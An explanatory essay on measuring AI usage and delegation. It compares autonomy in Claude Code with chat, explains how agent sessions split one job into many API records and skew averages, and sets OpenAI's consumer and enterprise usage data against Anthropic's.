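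"The same task" here means the same type of output. A website, for example, could be a page for a village fête or a booking system for a hotel chain. If people take bigger projects to Claude Code, some of the 0.25-point difference is due to differences between projects.

The models differed as well. Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among sessions that ran on Sonnet, the autonomy gap was 0.26 points, compared with 0.37 overall, so most of the gap remained. The comparison by output type left a gap of 0.25 points. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison that holds both model and output type constant. If their effects don't overlap, the model accounts for 0.11 points and output type for 0.12, which leaves about 0.14. More would be left if they do overlap, for example because people choose Opus for the apps and websites that make up more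 of Claude Code's output.

The June test compares products, and each product has both private and business users. A freelance journalist might work on one article with Claude over 13 rounds of chat and have Claude Code draft the next from a folder of notes, which would put her on both sides of the comparison. The test is good evidence that people delegate differently in different products, but it can't show whether a business would delegate more than a consumer using the same product.

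The effect of the product itself is uncertain because people choose the product to suit the job. A journalist, for example, may open Claude Code only when she knows exactly what she wants, and then one prompt would have been enough in chat too. Anthropic could test this by comparing the same person's sessions in chat and Claude Code. Its survey project already sampled up to 20 sessions per person across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code.

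The June result is also the opposite of the November one. In November, the API showed lower autonomy than Claude.ai, perhaps because the API data break an agent's work into pieces.

### How agent software changes the API figures

An agent program such as Claude Code sends Claude a new request each time it has opened a file or run a test that Claude asked for. Anthropic notes in the March 2026 report that these smaller calls get separate task labels.

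For example, a request to add a login page might lead to API calls that resemble planning a system, writing code, changing a database, testing software and writing documentation. The job would then appear under five O*NET tasks, some of them many times, instead of the one it would appear under in a Claude.ai chat.

Agent sessions can change the API's averages even if no existing customer does anything differently. Suppose ordinary API jobs take one request each, and 75% of them are automated. Agent sessions take 50 requests each, and Claude labels only 40% of those requests as automated because many contain just the contents of a file. If agent sessions are 1.5% of all jobs, they produce about 43% of the records, and the API's automation rate falls from 75% to about 60%.

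Programming is well paid, so splitting each coding job into more records also raises the average US wage for API tasks, even if the number of coding jobs stays the same. Between November and February, that average rose, while the average for the tasks people bring to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90.

The June 2026 report reduces this problem by showing Claude Code separately from the rest of the API, so more Claude Code use no longer changes the figures for other API traffic. But coding tools that other companies build on the API can still split their jobs in the same way. Anthropic also combines ordinary chat with Cowork, so the conversational side of the comparison now includes some agent work. The report's main text gives no average autonomy or automation rate for the API, so it doesn't update the November comparison on either measure.

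Counting who makes each decision might be a better way to measure delegation when jobs are split across several records. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. It counted planning decisions, such as which approach to take, separately from execution decisions, such as which files to change. Unlike average ratings from 1 to 5, these counts can be added up across the pieces of a split job. If the user makes 2 of the 10 decisions in a job, the total is still 2 of 10 after the job is split into ten records, as long as the classifier can recognise the decisions in each one.

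The splitting of one job into many requests is likely to affect more than coding. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly users of Codex, the company's coding agent, have grown 108-fold in legal departments since February, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 5-fold among engineers. Without the starting numbers, these multiples don't show how many people in legal departments use Codex, but they do show that agents are spreading to other kinds of office work. If legal departments' agents also send many requests per job, legal tasks will take up a growing share of records, as coding did.

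### OpenAI's consumer and business data

OpenAI also publishes usage data for individuals and for businesses. Its figures help show whether the contrast between Claude.ai and the API holds elsewhere for the kinds of task people bring, but hardly at all for delegation.

Consumer use seems to vary a great deal from one company to another. OpenAI and academic researchers studied messages from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use, and that programming was a relatively small share. On Claude.ai, 54% of conversations in November were coursework or personal, and about a third were computing tasks. Work's share was therefore at least 16 points lower on consumer ChatGPT than on Claude.ai, a difference more than half as large as the 28-point gap between Claude.ai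 and the API.

That comparison is rough because the ChatGPT study counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. If someone sends 20 messages about a work contract in one conversation and then asks four single-message questions about dinner, each in a separate conversation, work makes up 20% of their conversations but 83% of their messages.

OpenAI has published newer data from 100,000 consumer conversations. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work-related messages declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. It also notes that people who used their own accounts at work often persuaded their employers to buy enterprise accounts. Their work then disappears from the consumer figures, although they may be doing it in much the same way. The same could happen on Claude.ai, because the January samples leave out Team and Enterprise plans.

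OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* comes closest to comparing different customers of the same product. Writing, research, programming and analysis account for most messages in an organisation's first three months, and technical teams are among the heaviest users. Programming is one of the main uses at work but a small one among consumers, even though both groups use a chat window. This suggests that some of the difference in tasks between Claude.ai and the API comes from the customers rather than the format. However, habits may change after the first three months, and the study doesn't measure how much people delegate.

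OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) covers both chat and the API but measures mostly volume. ChatGPT messages grew 8-fold in a year, while each organisation's use of reasoning tokens on the API grew 320-fold. Reasoning tokens are the text a model produces while working out an answer, and one difficult request can use thousands of them. Token use could therefore rise steeply without any increase in the number of tasks.

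In the same report, users estimate that they save 40 to 60 minutes per day. Claude's estimates for November imply a saving of about 2 hours 50 minutes per *conversation* on Claude.ai. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Claude's estimates include tasks that users would never have done by hand, while workers who estimate their own savings are more likely to compare their day with the one they would otherwise have had.

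| Source | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | Conversations |
| Anthropic, API | Single exchanges |
| OpenAI, consumer study | Messages |
| OpenAI, business API use | Reasoning tokens per organisation |
| US Census Bureau survey | Firms |

The Census Bureau's survey gives each firm equal weight, regardless of how much it uses AI. By this measure, 9.7% of US firms were using AI in August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023, as Anthropic noted in its September report. A sample of API records instead weights firms by the number of requests they send.

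Counting people and counting messages can give different results even within one set of data. In workplace figures reported by TechInformed, industries differed more in which tasks people had tried than in each task's share of messages. For example, many bankers might try AI for tax work but still send most of their messages about drafting emails.

Using the same list of tasks isn't enough to make results comparable either. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) also uses O*NET, but it draws on public chat data and divides each chat among occupations in proportion to how many of their tasks are similar to it in meaning. It finds less educational use than Anthropic does and more use for protective services, which include police and firefighters. The differences could come from the users or the matching method, and running both methods on the same conversations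 would show which.
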